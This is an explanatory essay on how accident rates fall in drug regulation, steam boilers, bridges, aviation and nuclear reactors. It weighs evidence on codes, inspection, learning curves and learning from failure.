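In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 amendments had done patients more harm than good. American companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Some of the fall would have happened anyway. Henry Grabowski and colleagues later estimated that, over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser. On those figures, the stricter American rules might have halved the number of new drugs per dollar.

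Beta-blockers, which slow the heart, are the critics' best example. In a Norwegian trial published in 1981, 152 of 939 heart attack survivors on a placebo died, compared with 98 of 945 who took the beta-blocker timolol. The drug saved one life for every 17 patients who took it. If 100,000 Americans a year would have taken it, each year of delay led to nearly 6,000 deaths that it would have prevented. But the FDA approved timolol for this use within months of the trial, and without such a trial nobody could have been confident that it worked. British doctors had been prescribing a related drug, practolol, since 1970. Its maker withdrew it from general use a few years later because it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining. American patients avoided that harm because the FDA had not approved practolol.

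The harms and benefits of faster drug approval are easier to compare after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. They did not count harm from drugs that stayed on sale. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reports that 26.7% of drugs approved after the 1992 law gained a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it.

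Philipson's estimate is good evidence for hiring more reviewers but weaker evidence for shortening trials, because the fees mainly reduced the time that finished applications spent waiting. Downing's results also suggest that fast review is not dangerous in itself. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had about half as many later safety problems as the rest, while those approved just before a deadline had nearly twice as many. Reviewers may decide easy cases sooner and make worse decisions when rushed. Companies can also run trials faster without making them smaller, as they did for the Covid-19 vaccines.

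Whether more testing is worthwhile depends on what the drug is for. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, and an extra year of trials would reliably catch the 4% of new drugs that Lasser and colleagues expected to be withdrawn. The delay would save lives overall only if those bad drugs would otherwise have killed more than 25,000 people each, on average (1,000 ÷ 0.04). For a new sleeping pill or painkiller, a year's delay does little harm when doctors already have others that work, so the extra trials are easy to justify.

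The FDA already lets some drugs for serious diseases onto the market on less evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved this way in 2011–2020 later needed safety action, usually a new warning, but only two were withdrawn for safety reasons. Someone with a fatal cancer may reasonably accept that risk. But when a safe and effective treatment already exists, doctors should keep the new drug in reserve until more is known about it, as Lasser and colleagues recommended.

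## Bridges, buildings and boilers: codes written after failures

Drug regulators now look for harm before a product goes on sale, but the engineers who built the first high-pressure boilers and long iron bridges mostly learned of a danger when something burst or fell down. They then turned the lesson into a code, a set of written rules about materials, loads, thicknesses and inspections.

### Boilers that engineers could build but not explain

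James Watt's steam engines used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power for less coal, but Watt thought the risk of explosion was too great. His patent expired in 1800, and Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon built high-pressure engines. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson told this story to warn engineers who were starting to trust software with dangerous machinery, in a paper reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

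Steamboats were the first to use high-pressure engines widely. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097 between 1816 and 1848. A later historian put the deaths at 3,270.

Engineers fitted boilers with safety valves, which let out steam when the pressure got too high, and with lead plugs that melted when the boiler overheated. But the number of explosions kept rising. Leveson gives two reasons. Engineers had learned a lot about how steam behaved inside the engine but little about pressure, corrosion and decay in the boiler. They also assumed that careful people would run the boilers, but operators had little training and could get more work done by overriding the safety devices.

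The devices also dealt with only some of the causes. In 1866 Edward Marten, the chief engineer of an English boiler insurance company, presented a list of 1,046 explosions since 1800, which had killed 4,076 people. His paper, later reprinted in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, suggests a cause for 649 of them. Excess pressure caused 137, and shortage of water or a build-up of deposits caused 114. The rest came mostly from worn-out plates, bad construction and collapsing internal tubes. Valves and plugs that always worked would have prevented at most about two-fifths of these 649 explosions. Marten admitted that many of the causes on his list were probably wrong.

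Better science took a long time to reach the people who needed it. In 1830 the US government awarded its first research grant to the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, to study boilers. The institute's team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. But the institute printed only 500 copies of the report, and most people on the rivers never saw it. Thirty years after the experiments, an English jury still blamed an explosion in Leicester on steam decomposing into gases. According to Marten, the boiler actually exploded because the opening for cleaning it had weakened its shell.

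### Whether the steamboat laws worked

Early attempts to regulate steamboats failed in Congress. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat one bill, said he had never been in an accident on a steamboat and always asked whether the machinery was in good order before boarding. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed a law that year. The law required boiler inspections twice a year but did not say what inspectors should look for, and boat owners paid the inspectors $5 a visit.

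A second law, in 1852, was much stricter. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise it to one and a half times the working pressure. A weak boiler would leak or crack without exploding, because water under pressure stores far less energy than steam. The law also capped the working pressure, made boats carry a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with, and let inspectors license engineers.

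Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, tested the usual story that explosions were out of control until the government stepped in. They estimated how far passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi and its tributaries. Their yearly figures add up as follows:

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Person-miles (billions) | Deaths per billion person-miles |
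|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | 27 | 202 | 0.5 | 370 |
| 1831–1838 | 63 | 735 | 3.0 | 250 |
| 1839–1852 | 151 | 1,557 | 16.9 | 92 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 20.8 | 28 |

The death rate from steamboat boiler explosions fell 13-fold in about 29 years, or between 8% and 9% a year, slightly faster than the 7% a year for flying. It fell fourfold before the 1852 law and threefold after it. By the 1850s, a traveller's risk per mile of dying in a boiler explosion was about the same as the risk of dying in an American car in 1987, although steamboats also sank and caught fire.

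Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect. To test the 1852 law, they projected the earlier decline in the explosion rate forward. The actual rate in 1853–1860 averaged about 63% below the projection. The rate in 1853 was already lower than the one projected for 1860, which suggests that the law brought about more than seven years of ordinary progress almost at once.

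Some of that credit may belong to new equipment. Older pumps stopped feeding water to the boiler whenever the boat stopped, which is why most explosions happened at or near docks. Pumps that kept working when the boat stopped, and glass gauges that showed the water level, spread in the years just before 1852. Langlois and colleagues also got a weaker but still significant result when they pretended the law had passed in 1854 or 1856, so their method cannot date the change precisely.

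The death counts are uncertain too. *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the law passed. But the rates in Langlois and colleagues imply only 238 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, and about four in five American steamboat explosions happened on those rivers, based on figures in Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

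The law did not prevent the worst disaster. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, licensed to carry 376 passengers, blew up near Memphis with more than 2,000 people on board, mostly released prisoners of war. More than 1,500 of them died. Mechanics had just patched the ship's boiler with a plate thinner than the original (Thomson 2013, *Learning from Ignorance*).

### Why American boilers stayed dangerous for longer

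In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. Leveson explains the gap by the high standards that Britain had enforced since the late nineteenth century. The United States had about twice as many people, which accounts for only a small part of a 27-fold difference. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, gives a fairer comparison, based on the number of boilers:

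| Country, 1882–1892 | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 29 |
| Britain | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |

An American boiler was four times as likely to explode as a British one and nine times as likely as a German one. Engineers in all these countries had used high-pressure steam for decades and could read the same research, and American engineers had more explosions to learn from. The worse American record suggests that neither time nor accidents were enough to make boilers safe.

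Private companies did most of the inspecting in Britain, where the government did not regulate factory boilers until 1902. From 1859, insurers sold policies that included regular visits from an engineer. One company charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and 3 shillings to insure it. Inspectors came five times a year, looked inside the boiler on one of those visits, and recorded how corrosion was progressing. In the 1860s, about 2 in 10,000 insured boilers exploded each year, compared with about 6 in 10,000 for British boilers as a whole.

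Careful owners were probably more likely to buy insurance, so inspection may not explain the whole difference. Insurers covered about half of British boilers in the 1880s. If the insured half still exploded at a rate of 2 per 10,000, the uninsured half must have exploded at nearly 8 per 10,000 to give the average of 4.9.

France imposed safety standards on boilers in 1823, before any had exploded in the country and when it had only about 200 steam engines. Britain already had thousands of boilers when Parliament considered a standard in 1817, and making their owners replace them would have been impractical. From 1828 a French formula set the thickness of a boiler's walls according to its diameter and pressure. A boiler a metre across working at five atmospheres needed walls about 10 millimetres thick.

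In the 1860s, French boilers were still no safer than British ones. State engineers visited only once a year and did not look inside, so they could check that a boiler had the right parts but not whether it was rusting. France dropped the thickness rule in 1865 and gradually moved towards the British system. Fressoz thinks the French standards probably did make gas lighting safer sooner. London adopted similar oversight of gas lighting half a century later.

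American insurers also began inspecting boilers in the 1860s but attracted too few customers to lower the national rate. Many boilers were in remote sawmills or on farms. A contemporary account at Maritime History of the Great Lakes lists 157 explosions in cities and towns from 1886 to 1896, and 1,985 in the countryside. Legislators in several states rejected inspection laws because they thought the laws would burden owners of portable boilers. Part of the gap between the two countries is therefore due to where Americans used boilers, but inspectors also did not reach those places.

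In March 1905 an old backup boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people, and a boiler at another shoe factory in the state exploded the following year. These accidents led Massachusetts to adopt strict rules in 1908. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a national code in 1914, which most states later made law. According to Thomson, the rate of American boiler explosions was effectively zero by about 1970, even though power stations had raised steam pressures about sixteenfold. That was 170 years after Watt's patent expired, and over a century after British insurers had shown that frequent inspection worked.

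### Bridges that outgrew their designers' knowledge

Engineers who built long bridges had a different problem. A design that worked well at one size could fail at a larger one, for a reason that had hardly mattered before. Paul Sibly studied such failures for a doctoral thesis in 1977, and in a paper with his supervisor, Alastair Walker, he pointed out that the most important ones were about thirty years apart. The civil engineer Henry Petroski made the idea well known and retold the cases in American Scientist (2004):

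| Bridge | Year | Years since the last | Type | What the designers underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | | Cast-iron girder | Beams buckling sideways |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | 32 | Iron truss | The force of the wind |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | 28 | Steel cantilever | Buckling of the parts in compression |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | 33 | Suspension | Movement of the deck in the wind |
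| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | 30 | Steel box girder | Buckling of thin welded plates |

In several of these cases, a good record made engineers overconfident. The official who passed the Dee bridge disliked its design but virtually admitted that he approved it because so many similar bridges, all of them shorter, seemed to be working. The Tay bridge's engineer assumed a wind force barely a fifth of what it might have been on the night of the collapse, when a train with 75 passengers fell into the river. When the Quebec bridge collapsed, 75 of the 86 workers on it died.

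The Tacoma Narrows bridge shows how engineers can forget what they once knew. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied suspension bridges that wind had destroyed and stiffened his own with trusses and extra cables. His bridges were so steady that later designers thought the stiffening unnecessary and gradually left it out. Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* puts the weight of the Tacoma deck at less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge. Several other light bridges had already moved alarmingly in the wind. The Tacoma bridge fell in a wind of 42 miles an hour, and engineers put stiffening trusses on its replacement.

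Sibly and Walker suggested that thirty years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next. Younger engineers learn a method that works but not the reasons for its limits.

### How strong the thirty-year pattern is

The gaps are unusually regular. If the three middle collapses had happened at random dates between 1847 and 1970, the chance of every gap being at least 28 years would have been (1 − 4 × 28/123)³, or about 1 in 1,400.

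But Sibly and Walker studied 143 accidents, and deciding which of them belonged in the series took judgement. The Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio collapsed in 1967 and killed 46 people. The safety board, quoted in US Deadly Events' *1967 — Dec 15, Silver Bridge Collapse*, attributed the collapse to a form of cracking that engineers did not know could happen in such a bridge when it was designed in 1927. Adding this collapse would make the last two gaps 27 years and 3 years. It arguably doesn't belong, because the designers had not stretched an old design too far. Still, with so many accidents to choose from, the calculation of 1 in 1,400 greatly overstates the evidence. Sibly and Walker offered the timing only as "a point for discussion".

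Petroski's 1993 forecast is the better test. He predicted that the next major failure would come around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to the towers. Such bridges were quickly getting longer, and their cables had begun to shake in wind and rain. No large cable-stayed bridge fell around 2000.

Petroski instead counted two new footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which their owners closed in 1999 and 2000 because they swayed. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step. Once the bridges began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse. Designers had ignored this force because it was unimportant on shorter, heavier bridges, so the cause fits Sibly's theory well. But neither bridge collapsed, and engineers stopped the swaying in London by adding dampers.

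After the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, Petroski told Discover that the date "might still be in the range". He later excluded the collapse because undersized steel plates caused it, not a new kind of behaviour. Two cable-stayed bridges collapsed in 2018, one in Genoa from corrosion and one in Colombia from a design error, so neither supports his forecast. His theory is difficult to prove wrong because it can count a swaying footbridge and leave out a fatal collapse. Petroski expects the next test around 2030.

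The explanation for these failures is more convincing than the thirty-year timetable. Engineers repeatedly extended a successful design past the point where its assumptions held, and they usually had warnings. Petroski argued in a magazine published by the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006) that better theory and computers will not end such failures, because people grow complacent after success. This seems too pessimistic about how often they will happen. Engineers build far more long bridges than they did in 1847, so even if a major failure still came every thirty years, the failure rate per bridge would have fallen a great deal.

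### What modern codes aim for

Modern codes set a target for the probability of failure. Engineers express it as a reliability index, written β, which measures how far a structure's average strength exceeds the average load, in units of the uncertainty about both:

β = (average strength − average load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

Suppose a beam's strength averages 200 tonnes and its load averages 100, each with a standard deviation of 20. Then β = 100/√(400 + 400), or about 3.5. If strength and load both follow the normal distribution, the probability that the load exceeds the strength is Φ(−β), the share of a bell curve more than β standard deviations below the average, as *Comparative Analysis and Evaluation of Two Prestressed Girder Bridges* (2019) explains. For this beam it is about 1 in 4,900. If the average load were 10% higher, β would fall to 3.2 and the probability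 would more than triple, to about 1 in 1,400.

*A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design* (2025) gives the usual target reliability index for ordinary parts of a structure as about 3.5, and equates this to a failure probability of roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. An index of 3.5 corresponds more exactly to 1 in 4,300. However, the American bridge code applies the same index to a 75-year life, which makes the yearly probability about 1 in 320,000. The index also doesn't reflect how many people a failure would harm, so a footbridge at night and a crowded stadium have the same target unless the code sets a higher one for the stadium.

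### How often structures really collapse

The engineers Kumalasari Wardhana and Fabian Hadipriono studied more than 500 American bridge failures, including partial collapses, from 1989 to 2000. The country had about 600,000 bridges, so about one in 14,000 failed each year. That rate is about a third of 1 in 4,300, but more than 20 times the yearly rate that the American code implies.

Much of the gap comes from causes that the index leaves out. Floods caused about 53% of the failures, often by washing away the ground around the foundations, and overloading and collisions caused another 20%. Without these failures, the rate would be roughly 1 in 50,000 a year, still about six times the code's figure. Most of the bridges were also older than the code.

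Proske (2019) combined many studies of bridge collapses and found that the collapse rate has fallen over time to its lowest level. He concluded that the rate meets current targets for the weight of the bridge and its traffic, and agrees well with the failure probabilities that engineers calculate for real bridges. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the calculations need adjusting for things like human error. In *Bridge Collapse Frequencies versus Failure Probabilities*, Proske (2018) acknowledged that two such adjustment factors can easily make one number fit another, although he took care to justify the values he used.

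Calculated failure probabilities for buildings are on average higher than observed collapse rates, according to *Comparison of the collapse frequency and failure probability of buildings*. One likely reason is that real buildings have strength that designers don't count, such as partition walls that carry some load or neighbouring beams that take over from a weak one. Collapse rates also vary widely between countries, which suggests that a good code has little effect unless someone enforces it.

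Hidden strength makes collapses rarer than calculated, while floods, ship collisions and mistakes make them more common. A close match between the calculated and actual collapse rates can therefore be partly luck. Some structural engineers reject the comparison altogether because they use the calculated probability to compare designs, not to forecast collapses.

Recent collapses mostly had causes that engineers already understood:

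| Structure | Year | Deaths | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpass near Montreal | 2006 | 5 | Missing reinforcement and poor concrete |
| I-35W bridge, Minneapolis | 2007 | 13 | Steel plates about half as thick as needed |
| Morandi bridge, Genoa | 2018 | 43 | Corroded steel inside concrete stays |
| Champlain Towers South, Florida | 2021 | 98 | A pool deck weaker than the code required |
| Francis Scott Key Bridge, Baltimore | 2024 | 6 | A container ship hit a pier |
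| Government tower under construction, Bangkok | 2025 | About 90 | An earthquake, with suspected design faults |

Some of these structures showed warning signs before they failed. Just before the Montreal overpass fell, people saw chunks of concrete dropping from it, according to UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases*. A closer inspection might have helped there, but a better formula for strength would not have.

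Codes also do little for structures that already exist. In 1980 a ship hit the Sunshine Skyway bridge in Florida, and 35 people died. American bridge engineers published rules for designing against ship collisions in 1991, but the Baltimore bridge had opened in 1977 and its owner did not have to bring it up to the new standard. After it fell, federal investigators calculated that its risk of collapse from a ship collision had been almost 30 times the accepted limit. The owner had never done this calculation, although the method had been available for 33 years.

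## What brings accident rates down, and whether it can be hurried

Steamboat boilers, jets, reactors and medicines all became safer while use and accidents accumulated. The table compares the four industries. Boilers represent large structures because bridges and buildings have no early accident rate to compare with today's.

| Industry | Years | Exposure | Accidents | Fall in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
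| Jet airliners | 67 (1959–2025) | 998 million flights | 645 fatal accidents | About 300 times per flight, though the 1959 rate is uncertain |
| Nuclear power | 72 (1954–2026) | About 20,900 reactor-years | 3 to 10 core melts, depending on the definition | About 20 times between the years to 1969 and the years since, leaving out experimental reactors |
| Medicines | 88 (since the 1938 law) | Unknown number of patients | 462 products withdrawn for side effects by 2014 | No overall rate, but the share of new drugs withdrawn halved, from 2.9% to 1.4% |
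| Steamboat boilers, western rivers | 36 (1825–1860) | 41 billion person-miles | 288 explosions | 13 times in deaths per mile |

The number of accidents varies widely, from at most ten for reactors to 645 for jets. The number of years looks more consistent where the figures are good enough to compare. Steamboat passengers became ten times safer in about 26 years at the pace of 1825–1860, and airline passengers did so in 30 to 32 years at the pace since the 1970s. This hints that calendar time matters most, but the evidence comes from only two industries, and steel improved, customers grew richer and governments became stricter over the same years.

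### Why years, use and accidents are hard to separate

Years, use and accidents accumulate together, as they did for the invented vehicle in the first section, so a learning curve that fits well is weak evidence of what caused the improvement.

Changes of pace give a better test. Lapré explains in *Inside the Learning Curve* that researchers usually describe learning with a power curve, on which each doubling of total output cuts the cost by the same percentage. If accident rates worked this way, each doubling of total flights would cut the rate by the same percentage.

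The fatal accident rate for jets hasn't followed a power curve, on which each doubling of total flights cuts the rate by the same proportion. Jets had made 686 million flights by the end of 2014, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and 998 million by the end of 2025. Total flights therefore grew by about 45% between the middle of 2006–2015 and the middle of 2016–2025, while the fatal accident rate fell by 60%. On a power curve, each doubling would then cut the rate more than fivefold. Total flights probably doubled at least six times between 1959 and 1969, so the rate should have fallen by a factor of thousands in that decade, but it fell only about sevenfold. The rate's yearly decline has been steadier, at about 18% in the first decade, 7% from 1969 to around 2011 and 9% since.

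Another test is to compare places in the same period, which holds calendar time constant. American boilers were four times as likely to explode as British ones in the 1880s, and in 2018–2022 the risk of flying still differed 36-fold between groups of countries. These differences show that time alone does not make a technology safe.

American airlines show the opposite pattern, since companies with very different amounts of experience improved together. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reproduces accident rates for some of the larger ones. Their rates ranged from 7.9 to 95.5 accidents per million departures in 1957–1960, and from 1.0 to 7.8 in 1981–1986. Alaska Airlines improved the most, from 95.5 to 3.3, although it had far less flying of its own to learn from than American or United. Southwest, which began flying in 1971, averaged 2.9, about the same as airlines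 that had been flying for forty years. Each airline has few accidents, so luck affects these figures. But Southwest probably started at a low rate because the aircraft it could buy, the pilots it could hire and the rules it followed had already improved as a result of other companies' accidents.

### A learning curve based on experience

Duffey and Saull (2003) make the strongest claim that experience reduces accident rates. In *Errors in technological systems*, they examined ships, cars, aircraft, mines, hospitals and other sources of accidents over periods of up to about 200 years, and concluded that all the data follow universal learning curves.

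They assume that people learn from their mistakes, so the accident rate falls in proportion to its distance above the lowest rate people can reach:

dλ/dε = −k(λ − λₘ)

Here λ is the accident rate, ε is the accumulated experience (in flying hours, for example), λₘ is the minimum rate, and k is the speed of learning. Solving the equation gives an exponential curve:

λ = λₘ + (λ₀ − λₘ)e^(−kε)

where λ₀ is the rate at the start. Each further unit of experience removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable accidents, so progress is fast at first and then levels off.

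Duffey and Saull (2009), in *Managing and Predicting Maritime and Offshore Risk*, fitted the curve to the world's losses of ships over 500 tons from 1972 to 1998. If we measure experience in thousands of ship-years, they found that the yearly loss rate per thousand ships was 0.95 + 7e^(−ε/600). About 30,000 such ships were afloat at any time, so the fleet added 30 units of experience a year:

| Accumulated ship-years | Years at 30,000 ships | Losses per 1,000 ships a year |
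|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 600,000 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 1,200,000 | 40 | 1.9 |
| 1,800,000 | 60 | 1.3 |

If this theory is right, safety can be hurried. A fleet twice as large would reach any given accident rate in half the time, and calendar time would have no effect of its own.

The theory's predictions have not done well. The ship curve can never go below 0.95 losses per thousand ships a year, but insurers have recently counted about 30 large ships lost a year in a world fleet of roughly 100,000, or 0.3 per thousand. Duffey and Saull also put the lowest rate that any industry can reach at about one accident per 100,000 to 200,000 hours. By Boeing's count, jets have had 2,219 accidents of all kinds in 1,969 million flying hours, or one per 890,000 hours, even with the dangerous early years included.

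Their evidence covers fatal accidents at 114 airlines between 1970 and 2000, over about 725 million flying hours in total. They plotted each airline's fatal accident rate against its flying hours, and added Concorde (one crash in about 90,000 flights) and the space shuttle (two losses in 113 missions). The points fell close to a line on which ten times the experience corresponds to a tenth of the accident rate.

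But this line would appear even if no airline ever learned anything, because dividing a small number of crashes by the hours flown produces it almost automatically. Suppose every airline averages one fatal accident per 5 million hours. An airline that crashed once in 1 million hours has a measured rate of 1 per million hours, while one that crashed once in 20 million hours has a rate of 0.05 per million. Small airlines that never crashed would offset the high rates of those that did, but a rate of zero cannot appear on the logarithmic scale that Duffey and Saull used.

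The universal curve has a similar problem. *New Laws of Practice for Learning and Error Correction* (Duffey, 2008) rescales both axes to put different industries on one graph. The vertical axis becomes E*, the share of avoidable risk that remains, (λ − λₘ)/(λ₀ − λₘ). The horizontal axis becomes N*, the industry's experience so far divided by its experience when it reached its minimum rate, or by the most experience it has had. About 800 data points then lie near the curve E* = e^(−3N*). Duffey found the same curve for people practising ball tosses, typesetting and writing upside down.

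The rescaling makes every dataset end at N* = 1, when most of the improvement in the data has already happened. Any rate that falls quickly and then slowly will therefore look much like the universal curve. The rate the curve gives for the same amount of use also depends on where the data end. Suppose a technology starts at 10 accidents per million uses and its minimum is 1. If the data end at 100 million uses, that point is N* = 1, and the curve gives 1 + 9e^(−3), or about 1.4. If the data continue to 200 million uses, the same point is N* = 0.5, and the curve gives 1 + 9e^(−1.5), or about 3.0.

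Nobody can use this curve to forecast a new technology's safety without already knowing the technology's minimum accident rate and how much experience it will take to reach that rate. Comparing datasets can also require adjustments that are hard to justify. Duffey and Saull multiplied the learning constant for a set of American shipwrecks by 30 to make the data match the world record. They supported this factor with the ratio between the share of the world's ships that sank in a year (0.4%) and the share of wrecks that lay off American coasts (13%). It isn't clear why that ratio should measure experience, and they admit that the close agreement seems almost a coincidence.

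Duffey and Saull are probably right that accident rates tend to fall quickly at first and then more slowly, but their data don't show that experience causes the decline or that the same curve holds everywhere.

### Learning from failure and from success

If people learn from accidents, they should improve more after failures than after the same number of uneventful operations. Haunschild and Sullivan tested a version of this on American airlines from 1983 to 1997. They counted accidents and "incidents", lesser events that could have affected safety. Airlines with more of these events in the previous three years had slightly fewer afterwards, allowing for their size, age, profits and several other differences. Ten extra past events were associated with about 0.4 fewer events per 100,000 departures, when the average was 4.1.

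The variety of causes made much more difference than the number of past events. Airlines whose past accidents and incidents were one standard deviation more varied in cause had about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, a difference equal to 40% of the average rate. Once Haunschild and Sullivan accounted for this variety, the number of past events no longer had a clear effect.

They suggest that an airline which keeps having the same kind of accident tends to blame the pilot and stop there, while an airline with varied accidents has to look for deeper causes. An executive told them about two accidents at his airline in one year. In one, a pilot took off without removing ice from the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to put covers back on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The two seemed unrelated until the airline realised that both the pilot and the mechanics had been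 hurrying because it put so much emphasis on leaving on time.

Variety mainly helped airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets learned more from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology. This may be because a complicated company finds it harder to act on complicated lessons.

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. They found that organisations with past failures were less likely to fail again. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, organisations kept 89% of what they learned from failures a year later, compared with 34% of what they learned from successes. At those rates, knowledge from a failure would halve in about six years, and knowledge from a success in about eight months.

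University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) uses the space shuttle to show how differently people treat success and failure. In 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off the shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little about the problem. Early in 2003, foam fatally damaged Columbia and seven astronauts died. Investigators then recommended 29 changes. Desai, the researcher, advised studying small failures and near misses instead of waiting for a large failure.

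Learning from failure has not made rockets reliable, however. More than 5% of orbital launches still fail, and that rate has fallen little in fifty years. One likely reason is that engineers keep introducing new rockets, and many designs fly only a few dozen times. An airliner type makes millions of flights, so its makers have many more chances to find and fix its faults.

A statistical problem also makes some of this evidence look stronger than it is. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, generated random data in which each of 1,000 attempts had a 1% chance of failing, regardless of what had happened before. They applied the usual method, which predicts the chance of failure from the total numbers of successes and failures so far. The data contained no learning, but the method often indicated that past failures made new ones less likely, and the result was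 statistically significant about half the time.

The reason is that each stretch of attempts after a failure is a run of successes that ends in the next failure. The failure always comes when the number of successes in the stretch is highest, so successes seem to make failure more likely. After each failure the risk drops back to normal, so under this method the failure seems to have reduced it.

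Bennett and Snyder then studied more than 111,000 American liver transplants. The usual method showed strong learning from patients' deaths in a subset of these records, but it showed twice as much in random data built to match the records. With a better method, they found that a death within a day of the operation was associated with a slightly higher risk for the next patient at the same hospital, and they saw no direct evidence of learning from failure.

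Bennett and Snyder list the airline study and the rocket study among those that used similar methods, but say that this does not refute them. The airline study is probably less affected by the problem, because it counted only the last three years of accidents, which is close to the correction they recommend. The figures of 89% and 34% need more caution. Investigators learn a great deal from some individual accidents, as they did from the Comet and Chernobyl, but it is much less certain that organisations improve in proportion to the number of accidents they have.

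### The steps from an accident to a safer fleet

An accident makes later users safer only after people find the cause, devise a fix, get everyone to adopt it and replace the old equipment. The steps depend on different things, so wider use or more money shortens some of them much more than others:

| Step | What sets its length | How far people can hurry it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure reveals the danger | How rare the failure is and how much people use the technology | Far, with wider use or harsh tests, unless the harm takes years to appear | Rofecoxib's heart risk, mainly after 18 months of use |
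| Finding the cause | Evidence and skilled investigators | Usually to months | The Comet, with a fuselage in a water tank |
| Devising a fix | Whether the technology exists | Sometimes | Collision warnings, which took decades |
| Making it a rule | Politics, cost and resistance | Very far, if someone has the authority | Ground proximity warnings, about a year |
| Replacing old equipment | How long the equipment lasts | Only by refitting or scrapping it early | Airliners, 20 to 30 years |

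Wider use mainly shortens the wait for an accident. Suppose a hidden danger causes its first accident after 10 million uses, investigators need one year to explain it, regulators need two years to adopt a fix, and owners take twenty years to replace their equipment. With 1 million uses a year, the whole sequence takes 33 years. With 100 million uses a year, the first accident comes after five weeks, but the sequence still takes about 23 years. To shorten it further, people would have to investigate accidents, adopt fixes or replace equipment faster.

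Metal fatigue depends mostly on how many times the load changes, so the Comet's investigators could reproduce years of flights in weeks. Corrosion is harder to speed up because it depends on chemistry and time. The Silver Bridge stood for about forty years before cracking brought it down.

Some drugs cause harm only after a delay, which neither more money nor a larger trial can shorten. From the 1940s, American doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone, diethylstilbestrol, to prevent miscarriages. Some of their daughters developed a rare cancer in their teens and early twenties, and doctors discovered the connection in 1971. Even a trial of a million women in 1950 would have missed this cancer, because the daughters were not yet old enough to get it.

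A growing industry shifts to safer equipment faster. Suppose a new type of aircraft has a third the accident rate of the old ones, and airlines retire their old aircraft evenly over 25 years. If the number of aircraft stays the same, 40% are new after ten years, and the average accident rate has fallen by 27%. If the fleet grows by 5% a year, 63% are new after ten years, and the rate has fallen by 42%. Growth in flying can therefore lower the accident rate even if nobody learns from the extra flights. Nuclear power missed most of this benefit after the 1980s, since about half of today's reactors are at least 40 years old.

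### Submarines, vaccines and private planes

Some technologies became safe much faster, or much more slowly, than their years and use would suggest.

The first nuclear submarine, the US Navy's *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. By the Navy's account, its reactors have since run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. This doesn't conclusively show that Navy reactors are safer than civilian ones. If they had melted down at the civilian rate, the chance of a clean record would be 37% counting only the three large civilian accidents (one per 7,000 reactor-years), or about 4% using the longest list (one per 2,100). Naval reactors are also much smaller than those in power stations.

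The Soviet navy is the better comparison because it ran a large nuclear fleet in the same decades and faced the same physics. In 1961 the reactor of the submarine K-19 lost its cooling water, and eight of the crew died of radiation within weeks. In 1968 part of the fuel in K-27's reactor was destroyed, and more sailors died. Since the two navies had similar amounts of time, the difference in their accident records must come mostly from how they built and ran their reactors.

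Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the American naval reactor programme for more than thirty years. His organisation controlled reactor design, manufacturing standards and crew training. Engineers ran a full-size prototype on land in Idaho in 1953, before the *Nautilus* sailed, and crews trained on working reactors there. The Soviet navy hurried its first nuclear submarines into service to catch up.

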